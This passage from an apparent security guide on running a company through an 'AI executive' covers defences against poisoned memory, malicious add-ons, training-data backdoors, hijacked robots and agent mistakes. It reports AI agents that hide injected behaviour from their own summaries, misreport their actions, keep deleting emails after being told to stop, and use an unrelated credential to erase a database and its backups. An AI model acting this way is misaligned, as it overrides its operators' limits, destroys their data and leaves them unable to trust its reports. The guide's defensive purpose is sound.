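The harness should record which message or task produced each note. A note with no recorded origin suggests that someone has bypassed the harness, and a run of notes from one email is worth checking. Daily copies of the notes let the company restore a clean version, though it loses any genuine notes written since.

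The most reliable safeguard is to keep anything that authorises an action out of memory. The example company should take account numbers from its supplier records and payment limits from the harness. A false note in memory might then lead the AI executive to treat a higher price as normal for a supplier, but it couldn't redirect a payment or raise the payment limit.

### Malicious add-ons

Companies themselves install third-party add-ons, for example to read invoices or track parcels, and these may contain instructions for the model as well as ordinary code. An attacker can publish a harmful add-on or take over a popular one.

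In November 2026, Check Point Research, part of a cybersecurity company, reported on Haiou, an add-on for OpenAI's programming agent Codex that offered to remove the agent's restrictions. The add-on also permanently changed the agent's trusted instructions, which made the agent advertise another company's AI gateway (Drimel, 2026, *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk*). Check Point calls this "prompt adware". It works through plain text and configuration files, so a virus scanner that looks for harmful programs could miss it.

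Haiou was easy to spot because it advertised. A user who just said hello to the agent got an advertisement in reply, according to *A Free Codex Jailbreak Rewrites the Agent's Instructions* (Duggan, 2026). An add-on designed to steal money would avoid such an obvious sign. Duggan advises anyone who installed the package to check the agent's global instructions file.

The gateway is also a risk because its operator can read the messages it passes between a customer and one or more models, and could alter them. If the example company switched to a gateway to save money, the operator could change an account number on its way from the model to the harness. Nothing suggests that the gateway Haiou advertised did this.

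The chipmaker NVIDIA tested a stealthier attack through a software library, a package of ready-made code. The library checked whether Codex was in use and, if so, wrote a new instruction file for it. The file told Codex to add a five-minute delay to certain programs and not to mention this in its summaries. The delay was harmless, but the test shows that an agent's own report is poor evidence that nobody has tampered with it. In January 2026, a hacker demonstrated a backdoor in a shop attached to the popular agent Moltbot, according to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*.

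The example company should install few add-ons and keep a fixed copy of each approved version. If an add-on loads its instructions from a web page, its author can change them after approval, as happened with the editable "constitution" that Ash agreed to. Fixed copies don't receive security fixes, so somebody has to review updates regularly. Each add-on should run without access to the executive's instructions, its memory files or any credentials the add-on doesn't need. Comparing the hash of the executive's instructions before and after installation takes seconds and would have exposed Haiou.

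### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also influence the model before the company buys it. Much of the text used to train language models comes from the public internet, where anyone can publish. An attacker might plant documents there that teach a model to misbehave only when it sees a particular phrase. Security researchers call this hidden behavior a backdoor.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training text, which would make large models very hard to poison. The team included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The training sets ranged from 6 billion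 to 260 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words.

About 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor in models of every size tested. For the largest model, those documents made up fewer than two of every million training tokens. The trigger phrase made the models produce gibberish.

The study doesn't show that 250 web pages could make an AI executive steal. Gibberish is easy to teach and measure, and a backdoor that changed an account number at the right moment would probably be harder to create. The leading commercial models are much larger than 13 billion parameters, and the pattern may not hold at that size. An attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's selection process, and later training might weaken the backdoor.

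The risk may be more immediate if a company trains the model further on its own documents, a process called fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues found that in fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. If the example company fine-tuned its model on supplier emails, an outsider could add to the training data by emailing the company. At 20 emails a day, he would need 13 days to send 250, though a useful attack could take more or fewer emails.

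Testing is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because the testers don't know the trigger. The company can exclude unreviewed outside text from fine-tuning and ask the model's supplier how it screens training data. It should also rely on limits outside the model, because a poisoned model can't exceed a payment limit that the harness and the bank enforce.

### Renting a model or running one

Most small companies rent a hosted model, which runs on the supplier's computers. A company can instead download an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published, and run it on machines it controls, which changes whom the company has to trust.

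| Question | Hosted model | Model the company runs itself |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change it? | The supplier, and anyone who breaks into the supplier's systems | The company's administrators, and anyone who breaks into their accounts |
| Who can read its data? | The supplier may be able to, within the limits of the contract and the law | The company's administrators, and any firm that hosts its machines |
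| Who repairs it? | The supplier, often without the customer doing anything | The company, which must find, test and install each repair |
| What if the supplier withdraws? | The AI executive stops until the company connects another model | The existing copy keeps working, but improvements may end |

Running its own model would keep the example company's contracts off the supplier's computers, but a firm of 40 people is unlikely to have staff who can secure the machines and respond to a flaw at night. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers before the public knew about it. A company that runs its own model has to fix such flaws itself, and it still depends on the original developer for clean training data. A hosted model is probably safer for the example company, as long as its agreement with the supplier restricts what the supplier may keep and read.

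The company should request a fixed version of the hosted model, because a new one may respond differently to the same instructions. Suppliers eventually retire old versions, so this only postpones the change. If the answers to a few standard questions shift unexpectedly, the model, or something between it and the company, may have changed. Using a second supplier reduces the risk of a shutdown but gives another company access to the data and adds another credential to protect.

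### Administrators as hidden controllers

Administrators can rewrite the AI executive's instructions, tools and records without appearing in the register of principals. They can also disable the software that checks signatures. At the example company, the administrators include the engineer who installed the system, the IT contractor and staff at the firm that hosts the harness.

Most administrators need some access to the executive's accounts, memory, model or robot body to do their jobs, so the company can't remove all of it. It can require one administrator to propose a change and another to apply it. If the company has only one administrator, a director can approve the change after the administrator has explained it. This will delay some urgent repairs, so the company might let one person switch off a function without a second person's approval, but not add one.

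Each administrator should have a personal account protected by a physical security key, and should lose access on the day they leave. The harness should copy every log entry to storage that no single administrator can alter. This would make it easier to notice a setting changed without a matching request, a gap in the log, or a login by someone on holiday.

Security software can also give an attacker hidden control. The company Maiti describes used an AI agent to audit its fleet for exposed credentials and weak settings, and the network rules allowed security audit agents to connect to every machine. An attacker who took over that agent could reach the whole fleet. An auditing agent should be able to read settings but not change them, and the company should protect the agent's credentials as carefully as the AI executive's.

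### What a robot body adds

Suppose the example company gives its AI executive a robot body to attend board meetings and walk around the warehouse. The body brings cameras and microphones into rooms where the directors discuss contracts, dismissals and perhaps the AI executive itself. It also has wireless connections that a nearby attacker can try to use, and motors that can injure someone.

In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in several robots made by the Chinese company Unitree, including its G1 and H1 humanoids. The robots received Wi-Fi network names and passwords over Bluetooth, and they all encrypted this connection with the same key, which had become public. An attacker within Bluetooth range could put a command in the network name or password, and the robot would run it with full administrator rights. An infected robot could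 then attack other Unitree robots nearby. Later that month, Unitree said it had completed most of the repairs.

Researchers at Alias Robotics, a Spanish security firm, separately reported that a G1 sent data about its sensors and condition to servers in China every five minutes without notifying its user. This does not prove that anyone listened to conversations. But a company that brings a robot into a board meeting should know what the robot transmits, and a network specialist can measure that before the purchase.

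The simplest safeguard is to keep the robot out of confidential meetings. If it must attend, it needs a cover for each camera and a physical switch that disconnects the microphones, because an attacker can override a software mute setting. The company should turn off Bluetooth after setup, if the robot allows it, and put the robot on a network with no route to the payment system. Unexplained data traffic, or movement when the robot should be idle, may mean that someone else controls it.

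To prevent injuries, the robot needs a stop button that cuts power to its motors without going through its software. A walking robot can fall when it loses power, so staff should keep their distance and the company should test the button beforehand. Limits on speed and force also help, as long as an attacker can't change them over the wireless link.

The robot should not hold the bank credential or the directors' keys. It can be limited to listening, speaking and moving, while the harness runs elsewhere. A thief would then get the machine and any recordings stored on it, but no authority to make payments.

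People can't tell from a robot's face and voice whether they are hearing the AI executive, a recording or an attacker who has taken over the loudspeaker. If the robot tells a warehouse worker to release a pallet to a waiting driver, the worker should check that the order is in the company's own system before opening the gate.

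## Preparing for its mistakes when nobody attacks

Checking who gave an order doesn't catch mistakes in the order itself. If the AI executive enters the wrong customer, a worker may look up the order, find it in the company's system, and still load the pallet onto the wrong truck.

The right preparation depends on the cause of the mistake. For example, more memory won't help a system that never had information about a law. The table sorts an AI executive's failures into seven causes and shows how each might appear at the example company.

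| Cause | What it could look like | Early sign | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost information | It stops asking for purchase orders because the note about them no longer fits in the context window | It allows something its own rules forbid | Put the rule in software that runs every time |
| Overload | After a sale, 400 messages arrive and 30 never get an answer | The oldest open task gets older each day | A task list outside the model, and a limit on new work |
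| False belief about the world | It reorders cartons that are already on the shelf | Staff make the same correction twice | Regular counts by a person; small first orders of anything new |
| Ignorance of a rule | It sets wages without knowing the law on equal pay | It does something for the first time | A list of regulated acts that a person must look at first |
| Speed | It pays one invoice dozens of times overnight | A burst of nearly identical actions | A block on repeats, and an automatic pause |
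| Outage | The model stops halfway through payroll | Calls to the model slow down or fail | A log of each step, and staff who can finish by hand |
| A goal pursued beyond its authority | It lacks access for a task, so it uses a credential meant for something else | A credential in use for a new purpose | Narrow credentials, and a rule to stop when refused |

Real failures often combine several of these causes.

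### A shop under an AI manager

Andon Labs, the startup behind the vending machine trials, opened a shop called Andon Market in San Francisco in April 2026. The company signed a three-year lease, gave an AI agent named Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told the agent to make a profit. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set prices and opening hours, and hired the staff, according to *The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026).

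Luna's powers resemble those of the example company's AI executive. Andon Labs' *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name from the 13th day of trading, lists access to the bank account, purchasing, inventory, sales data, email, a phone system and the website. Luna told Sherwood News that it owned and operated the shop and that "de facto CEO" was a good description. It does not own the shop. Andon Labs is the staff's legal employer and, Fortune (2026) reports, guarantees their pay. Luna therefore has close to full control of stock and prices but limited authority over staff.

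The shop had lost $13,000 by late April, according to The New York Times' *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). Luna had predicted a profit within three months, but the founders called that unlikely in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Five months after the start in March, $61,186 of the $100,000 remained, according to NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* (2026). An SFGate reporter who visited in September found a balance of about $60,000 and revenue far below the cost of running the AI. He was the only customer on a sunny weekday afternoon, according to his account quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

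The fall of $38,814 is a poor measure of Luna's judgement. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which summarises a Bloomberg article, puts the rent at $7,500 a month, so five months of rent would come to $37,500 before wages and stock. Either sales covered much of the remaining cost or Andon Labs paid some bills from another account, and the published figures don't show which. Many new shops run by people also lose money, and Andon Labs had no similar shop with a human manager for comparison.

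Luna, an AI store manager, repeatedly ordered candles and failed to arrange staff for the shop's opening. It also bought 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the bathroom, then mistook them for stock and offered them for sale, according to SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026). IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts* reports that Andon Labs considers poor memory one of the biggest causes of Luna's errors.

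### The worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts

Luna wrote an employee handbook after someone asked whether the shop had basic workplace rules. Under the handbook's attendance policy, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a written warning, and further lateness to reduced hours or dismissal. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* describes what happened next, based on Andon Labs' own account.

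One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and once opened the shop 68 minutes late on a Sunday while working alone. Luna excused each incident. When the worker promised to arrive at 10:45 one morning, Luna replied that this was "no problem at all" because the first hour was always quiet. The worker clocked in at 11:08. Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals, according to TechFeed, which summarises a report by The Decoder.

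A simple counter would have flagged the problem much sooner. The worker was on time for only six shifts, so the third late arrival must have come by the ninth shift. If those three fell within 30 days, a warning would have been due under the policy well before the 17th. But only unexcused lateness counted, and Luna habitually excused people in advance, which could have kept the count at zero even if Luna had remembered the rule.

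Luna did not act until an Andon Labs employee intervened. He asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found it and proposed a documented verbal warning, going no further partly because no earlier formal step was on file. The employee then told Luna that staff had already spoken formally with the worker in person several times, and asked it to consider whether the job was really right for this person. Luna then recommended dismissal. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs later conceded that the question was leading, according to Profile's *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека*, a Russian report on TIME's coverage.

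People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026) reports that Luna itself had advised that a person handle the conversation.

Stan writes that before this, Luna had spent months issuing progressive warnings and arranging extra training, while Mint says it issued no warning. Luna's message about the empty file fits Mint's version better. The accounts may differ because Andon Labs' staff held conversations in person that seem not to have been recorded in the file Luna was using.

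The handbook had dropped out of the text Luna was working from, and the conversations between humans had apparently never been in it. A verbal warning was a reasonable proposal based only on what was on file. If the example company's warehouse manager warns a worker in the corridor, he should enter the warning in the staff record the same day, because the AI executive has no other way of learning about it.

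Luna's final recommendation depended heavily on the person asking. The worker's conduct hadn't changed since the first answer, but the operator had supplied new facts and a strong hint. A company that wants an independent opinion from its AI executive should state the facts and the question neutrally and keep a record of both. Otherwise a manager could steer the system to the answer he wants and present it as the system's decision.

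Andon Labs also replayed the case on seven models. It said in its public announcement, which NDTV reproduces, that most models would have done the same as Claude Opus 4.8, which Luna was using at the time. (Stan names an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.) If a person assembled the record before each model received it, the replay tested only the last step. The more serious failure came earlier, when nobody had asked a question and Luna let the lateness continue.

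Luna erred towards leniency, and Petersson said a human boss would have dismissed the worker much sooner. A company shouldn't count on that leniency lasting. Petersson told TIME that developers increasingly train models to be ruthless and pursue goals, and that people may not want to live in a future where such models can fire them. A harsher AI manager with an incomplete file could dismiss someone over late arrivals that a colleague had approved.

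The same worker once messaged Luna about leaving the shop during a shift. Luna replied at once that nobody else was there and told the worker to come back. The front-door camera then showed an empty shop with its door open, and Luna filed a report to Andon Labs. Luna noticed the problem within minutes but could not lock the door or staff the counter. The example company needs a named employee who lives nearby and will answer the phone when its AI executive sees something similar.

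### Losing instructions as work piles up

When a long-running agent's context window fills up, many harnesses use compaction, in which a model replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. The summary usually preserves the main task but may omit a short restriction on how to do it. If that happens, the agent continues without hesitation, even though the rule is no longer in its context.

Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) at Meta, lost part of her inbox this way in February 2026. By her account on X, she asked an agent running on the OpenClaw software to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she approved. This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, which triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction to wait. It began deleting emails. She told it to stop from her phone,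 but it kept going until she ran to the computer it was using and shut it down.

Yue noticed because she was watching. The example company's AI executive works through the night, so the directors might see only the result. A permission setting would have protected Yue better than any wording of the instruction. If the agent's email tool could label messages but not delete them, a forgotten instruction would have led to only some wrong labels. If the executive needs to delete things, the harness can hold each deletion until someone approves it, even when the instruction is no longer in the context window.

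Comparing what happened with what the rules required is a better check on an AI executive than asking it to recite its rules each morning. Luna found its handbook as soon as someone asked for it, so it would probably have passed such a quiz and still excused the next late arrival. At Andon Market, a report listing 17 late clock-ins next to six recorded incidents would have exposed the problem without anyone questioning Luna. Ordinary software can produce that report every week.

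Overload causes further loss of information, as it did when Vendo lost track of orders in the Fortune trial. Suppose the example company receives 50 requests an hour during a sale, and its AI executive can finish 40. The backlog grows by ten an hour, so after an eight-hour day 80 customers are waiting, and the last will wait another two hours. If the list of open requests exists only in the context window, some requests will also disappear from the list.

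The harness should therefore keep the list of requests, give the model one at a time and mark a request as finished only when another system confirms it. A refund stays open until the bank or card company confirms it, even if the model has reported the payment. The age of the oldest open request is a useful warning because it rises before customers complain. When it passes a set limit, the harness can send new requests to staff, who will need some practice handling them.

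### Mistaken facts and unknown rules

An AI executive knows the warehouse only through records, messages and perhaps photographs, and it may fill the gaps with plausible guesses. At a café in Stockholm that Andon Labs also runs, an agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs although the kitchen had no stove. It suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, but staff pointed out that they would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, according to Andon Labs' account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026).

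Mona's guesses would have been sensible in a typical kitchen but were wrong in this one. A human cook would have noticed on the first morning that there was no stove. The company can supply much of this knowledge by having on-site staff write a short description of the premises, which the harness adds to every purchasing task. The description should cover what can't be done at the site as well as what can.

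Correcting an AI executive's false belief once may not be enough. Luna repeatedly mistook a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster in photographs of the shop floor, and it kept asking an employee, Felix Carson, to remove it. This mistake was only annoying, but a similar one could be expensive if the AI misread a shelf label and ordered $10,000 of stock each time. Staff need a way to enter corrections in the inventory record itself, because the AI may no longer have access to a chat reply when it looks at the next photograph.

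An AI executive's false reports about its own actions are harder to catch. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) lists false statements about what Luna had done at the shop and an attempt, caused by system errors, to hire someone in Afghanistan. An AI wrote this summary, so it is weak evidence for the details. Even so, a director who wants to know whether the AI executive placed an order should ask the supplier or read the supplier's confirmation.

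Nothing in the shop reveals that an AI manager doesn't know a rule, the way it might reveal a false belief. Luna pays one man $24 an hour and two women $22. It told The New York Times that the man had more experience. California law allows employers to pay more for experience, but they must be able to show that experience explains the difference. Nothing published shows whether Luna checked this before setting the wages. bzh.life reports that Luna also failed to say it was an AI during some job interviews.

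Legal mistakes can build up unnoticed. Underpaying a full-time worker by $2 an hour comes to $4,160 a year. If the example company's AI executive repeated this mistake for 15 people, the company could owe $62,400 for each year before someone complained, plus legal costs. The model may well be able to state the relevant law when asked and still fail to apply it when filling in a wage field, as may have happened with the vending machine agents' onion contract.

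A lawyer or an experienced manager can list the regulated acts in an afternoon. For this firm, they would cover hiring, pay, dismissal, customer data, product safety and advertising claims. The harness can recognise most of them by the tool in use or the field the model is about to change. The first act of a new kind, such as the first sale abroad or hiring the first employee under 18, also deserves attention because no past case shows that the AI executive handles it correctly.

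### Deleting the backups too

Most of these mistakes leave time for a correction, but a deletion may not. In April 2026 Cursor, a programming agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, took nine seconds to erase the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described the incident on X.

By Crane's account, the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when its credential failed. It found another credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. PocketOS had created that credential to manage web domains, but it gave much wider access, including the power to delete volumes. Railway kept the volume's backups inside the same volume. The newest separate copy was three months old, so PocketOS's customers had no record of bookings for people who were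 arriving to collect cars. Railway later recovered the data.

The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. This is plausible, but when a model explains its own actions, it may simply give the reason that sounds most likely. Crane put much of the blame on Cursor and Railway. His own company had also left a powerful credential in a file the agent could read, and any one of the three companies could have prevented the loss.

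PocketOS had backups, but the mistake they were meant to repair destroyed them too. For each credential an AI executive can reach, the reviewer should identify the most destructive single command it allows and which copies of the data would remain afterwards. The review must include credentials in forgotten files, because the agent at PocketOS used one that nobody had given it for this work.

The example company could copy its orders, supplier records and payroll every night to an account with a different provider. The harness could add copies to this account but not change or delete any for 30 days. A mistake would then destroy at most one day's records. Someone should also restore a copy onto a spare machine every few months and check that the orders are readable, because the company can't be sure a backup works until it has tested one.

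Action beyond authority also contributed to the PocketOS incident. An agent pursuing a goal may treat a missing permission as a technical problem to get around, even if it has no harmful aim and nobody has deceived it. Pressure to finish makes this more likely, especially if the agent hasn't been told when to give up. Early signs are that it uses a credential for a new purpose or keeps trying after a refusal. The board should instruct the agent that reporting a task as blocked is acceptable, and the harness should suspend the task after a second refusal and alert a person.

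### Half-finished work and runaway repetition

An outage is usually easy to notice because the AI executive stops answering. The supplier's model may be down, a credential may have expired, or the company may have run out of prepaid credit. Restarting the system can do more damage than the outage. Suppose the model fails on payday after paying 23 of the 40 employees, and the only record of its progress was in the context window. The restarted agent may pay all 40, including the 23 it has already paid, or assume that payroll is complete and leave 17 unpaid.

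The harness should write each payment to a log before sending it and again when the bank confirms it. After a restart, it can compare the log with the bank's records and continue from the right place. If a payment appears in the log without a confirmation, the harness should check with the bank whether it went through before sending it again.

Automatic retries without this check can turn a brief outage into a large loss. Suppose the bank pays the carton supplier's $18,400 invoice, but its confirmation never arrives. The AI executive concludes that the payment failed and keeps repeating it, because each new confirmation also goes missing. At 20 payments an hour, the company pays out $368,000 an hour. If the loop starts at 6 p.m., the company will have made 108 payments and spent nearly all of its $2 million before midnight. Every payment is below the $50,000 ceiling and goes to a genuine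 supplier on file.

If the AI executive pays an invoice twice, the supplier, unlike a thief, would probably return the money. But the company might miss payroll in the meantime. To prevent this, the harness can block any second payment with the same supplier and invoice number until a person has checked it.

The losses at Knight Capital, a large American stock-trading firm, show how much damage a fast automated error can do. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the error in an order of October 2013. When Knight installed new software on its eight trading servers, a technician missed one, and no second technician checked the work. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on an old function, and that function was still present on the server the technician missed.

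When the market opened on 1 August 2012, the eighth server began running the old function, which no longer tracked how many shares it had already traded for each order, so it kept trading. In 45 minutes, Knight's system made over four million trades in 154 stocks while handling 212 customer orders. The unwanted positions cost the firm more than $460 million.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Staff then made the problem worse in their first attempt at a repair. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function on those too. Knight also had no control that would stop new orders when the firm's total position passed a set amount.

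Knight's software was not a language model, and it acted far faster than an AI executive that pays invoices. But the example company has far less money to lose, so even a much slower error can ruin it. Its harness should count payments and their total value, and pause when either goes well above its level in the busiest normal hour. It should then alert a named person on their phone, and a second person if the first doesn't answer. Before staff undo a change to the AI executive, they should know what the older version will do with the current records.

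### One mistake in every department

An AI executive that runs purchasing, staffing and the accounts can act on a wrong belief in all three within minutes, whereas in a company with human managers the belief usually has to pass through several people before it affects the whole company.

Suppose a parcel carrier tells the example company that it will suspend collections from 3 to 7 December. The AI executive records the dates as 3 December to 7 January. It cancels the order for Christmas stock, takes 12 warehouse workers off the schedule and delays payments to suppliers to save cash for a bad month. Each decision would be sensible if the recorded dates were right. By the time someone notices the error, the stock may have gone to a competitor and some of the workers may have found other jobs.

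In a company run by people, a buyer, a warehouse manager and a finance manager would each have had a reason to question the date. If each had an independent 60% chance of noticing the mistake, the chance that all three missed it would be 0.4³, or 6.4%. One system with the same 60% chance would miss it 40% of the time. Human colleagues are less independent than this, because they talk to each other and may defer to a confident boss. But the warehouse manager sees the carrier's driver every afternoon and could ask him about the date.

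Comparing records also becomes less useful. The purchasing plan, staff schedule and cash forecast would all show a quiet December because the AI executive based all three on the same note. A director who checked them against each other would find that they agreed and might be reassured. The director would need to check them against the carrier's original message instead.

Staff at Andon Market raise some of the missing objections. Carson sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. In an IEEE Spectrum interview quoted by Slashdot, he described the work as almost like running the store himself while an AI keeps a checklist. The baristas in Stockholm put Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them. But shop staff can only question what they see, so they are unlikely to notice a bad forecast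 or a wrong entry in the accounts. An employee who depends on the AI for shifts may also hesitate to contradict it.

The example company can restore some of this resistance by naming one person in each area who may pause a decision. That person needs information that hasn't passed through the AI executive, so the warehouse manager should receive the carrier's messages directly. He also needs a way to reach the directors without going through the system he is questioning. Using a second AI agent to raise objections is cheaper, but both agents may miss the same problems.

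The harness can help the warehouse manager decide what to check. If it records which message produced each note, it can count how many decisions depend on that note. A date that affects only one delivery needs no special attention. If a date has changed the stock orders, the schedule and the cash forecast in a single morning, the harness can send him the original message before any of those changes takes effect.

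## Limiting its authority and requiring a second approval

The harness can hold a change until the warehouse manager has seen the original message, but holding every change would limit the AI executive to the number the staff had time to read. An authority table therefore sets out in advance which changes to hold. It lists the actions the AI executive can take and whether it may take each one alone, after a delay, or only with a person's approval.

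### Filling in an authority table

A reviewer splits each power on the list into separate actions, because one power can include both trivial and ruinous ones. For each action, the reviewer estimates the largest loss it could cause and asks whether the company could undo the action. The estimate should include later effects, so editing a supplier's bank details counts as a large action, as the carton fraud showed.

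The AI executive can act alone if the company could reverse the action or easily afford the loss, as long as a cap limits the total. Large actions that the company can't undo need a person's approval. A delay suits the actions in between, where someone would probably notice a mistake within a day or two. The delay also makes an action easier to undo, because a director can cancel a pending payment but may never recover one that has been sent.

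A delayed action goes ahead if nobody responds, so a delay protects the company only if someone checks the queue. Requiring approval is safer because nothing happens until someone approves the action, but this can stop work when the approver is ill, so each approver needs a deputy.

Before deciding that an AI can take an action alone, a reviewer should ask who else it affects, as well as how much money is involved. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, discusses an AI assistant that a gym customer used to book classes. Very little money was at stake, but the assistant reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this.

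In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber agencies from five countries recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Likelihood is hard to use against an attacker, who can deliberately cause an unlikely action, but it is more useful for mistakes. If the AI executive often gets a certain action wrong, the company can move that action to a stricter class.

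The example company could define a "small" payment as $20,000 or less, which is 1% of its cash and enough to cover the largest invoice it normally receives.

| Power | Acts alone | Acts after a delay | Acts only with human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | Up to $20,000 to an account it has paid before, if the invoice matches a purchase order; refunds up to $30 | First payment of up to $20,000 to a new supplier, after 24 hours | Larger payments, invoices without a matching order, changes to a supplier's bank details |
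| Prices | Changes within 10% of the price a director last confirmed, but never below cost | Larger changes to a single product, after four hours | Prices below cost; large changes to many products at once |
| Payroll | Usual wages to the usual accounts | A change to an employee's bank details, after two working days and a message to the phone number already on file | Hiring, dismissal and any change in pay |
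| Contracts | Negotiating and drafting | Orders of up to $20,000 for usual stock, sent at the end of the day | Signing anything else |
| Changes to its own tools | Switching off a tool, but not a log or an alarm | Nothing | Everything else, with an administrator making the change |

Limits on price changes should be measured from the price a director last confirmed. If the rule allowed a 10% change from yesterday's price, the AI executive could cut a price by 10% every day and have it below half within a week, since 0.9⁷ is about 0.48. Payroll rules need a list of employees' names as well as a total. If monthly wages come to $160,000, a rule that allows the total to vary by 2% leaves $3,200 a month, enough to pay an invented employee.

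The harness should assign the class from the tool and the values in the call, not from the model's description of its action, because a fooled model could describe a new supplier as an existing one. The six agencies also want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when an action needs human approval.

### Enforcing the limits outside the model

If the directors wrote the table into the AI executive's instructions, a capable model would usually follow it, but hidden instructions could override it, compaction could drop it, or a customer could persuade the model to make an exception. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, part of a risk list from a non-profit security community, recommends that the systems that receive an agent's requests check each one against a policy, instead of letting the model decide what it may do. At the example company, those systems are the harness and the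 bank.

The six agencies illustrate the danger with a hypothetical procurement agent. An organisation gives the agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only on the day it starts work. An attacker later takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and changes contracts and approves payments through it. This triggers no alert, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. A check on each payment could have stopped this if it compared the payment with a limit instead of only confirming who made the request.

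The bank should enforce the payment limits too, since a thief with a stolen credential can bypass the harness. If the bank can't set the limits the company wants, the company can give the AI executive a separate account with $100,000 in it and no overdraft. The finance manager tops it up each morning from an account that the AI executive's credential can't access. Anyone who takes over the AI executive can then steal only the balance, and the finance manager will notice the next morning that the account is empty. An automatic top-up would save her a few minutes a day, but it would keep adding money that the thief could steal.

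The bank can't judge a price or a contract, so the harness has to enforce limits on both. It can give the AI executive a tool that sends a draft contract to a director, and no tool for signing one. The $3.6 million supply agreement from the exposure calculation would then need a human signature.

### The exposure under the new limits

Under the original limits, a thief could take $2 million in two hours. A daily cap of $100,000 limits the loss to that amount for the day. The cap still leaves room for ordinary payments if the company's 30 invoices a day average $2,000, or about $60,000 in total. Payroll needs a separate limit, and a person needs to approve an exception for a large Christmas order.

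The cap should cover any 24-hour period, not each calendar day. Otherwise a thief could take $100,000 just before midnight and another $100,000 just after it.

A 24-hour hold on new payees keeps money from reaching an unknown account until the next day. The harness and the bank should treat any unfamiliar account number as a new payee, even if the name belongs to an old supplier. The next table shows the most a thief could take through payments to a new account, assuming he works as fast as the limits allow and no new money comes in.

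| Limits | Stopped after 2 hours | Stopped after a weekend (60 hours) | Stopped after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: $50,000 each, 20 an hour | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Ceiling of $20,000 each, 20 an hour | $800,000 | $2 million | $2 million |
| The same, with a cap of $100,000 in any 24 hours | $100,000 | $300,000 | $2 million |
| The same, with a 24-hour hold that nobody checks | $0 | $200,000 | $2 million |
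| The same, with a person who spots the fraud during the hold | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The last column shows that the limits achieve little on their own. A cap of $100,000 a day gives the company 20 days to notice a theft before the account is empty, but directors who read the accounts monthly may not look until day 30. A daily list of payments, sent straight from the bank to the finance manager, would probably save more money than halving the cap.

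The hold should last one full working day, because a 24-hour hold would let a thief who adds his account on a Friday evening collect the money on Saturday evening, before anyone returns to work. The hold does not protect against fraud by a supplier that the company already pays, so the third row shows the exposure to such fraud.

### Splitting payments and raising limits

A thief who can't send $60,000 without approval can send four payments of $15,000. The harness should add up payments to each supplier and each account number over a day and over a month, and apply the approval limit to the totals. The thief may then use several accounts, so the company also needs the overall cap. He can still take small amounts for a long time, and the company can detect that only by comparing payments with goods received.

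The AI executive might split payments even when no attacker is involved. If orders under $20,000 go through in minutes and larger ones wait for a director's approval, an agent instructed to keep the warehouse full may start placing several small orders instead of one large one. A run of payments just below a limit is worth investigating whatever the cause.

A patient attacker can also get past the hold on new payees. He registers as a supplier, bills $40 for a box of labels and waits for the hold to expire and the payment to go through. A month later he sends an invoice for $19,000, which isn't held because the company has paid him before. The harness can counter this by raising a new supplier's limit slowly, for example by allowing no more than twice its largest undisputed payment until someone has confirmed that the business exists.

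Raising the limits is more dangerous than splitting payments because it defeats every other measure at once. The account that runs the AI executive should not have permission to edit the limits, and raising them should require the three directors' signatures and the two-day wait set out in the register of principals.

An agent may also gain authority by delegating, since some systems can create further agents to handle parts of a task. If ten such agents each had a daily cap of $100,000, they could together pay out $1 million a day without anyone raising a limit. The cap should therefore apply to the agents' combined spending. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would also prohibit agents from changing their own privileges, and would allow delegation without approval only if it expires and leaves a record of who granted what.

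### Whether a second AI can supervise the first

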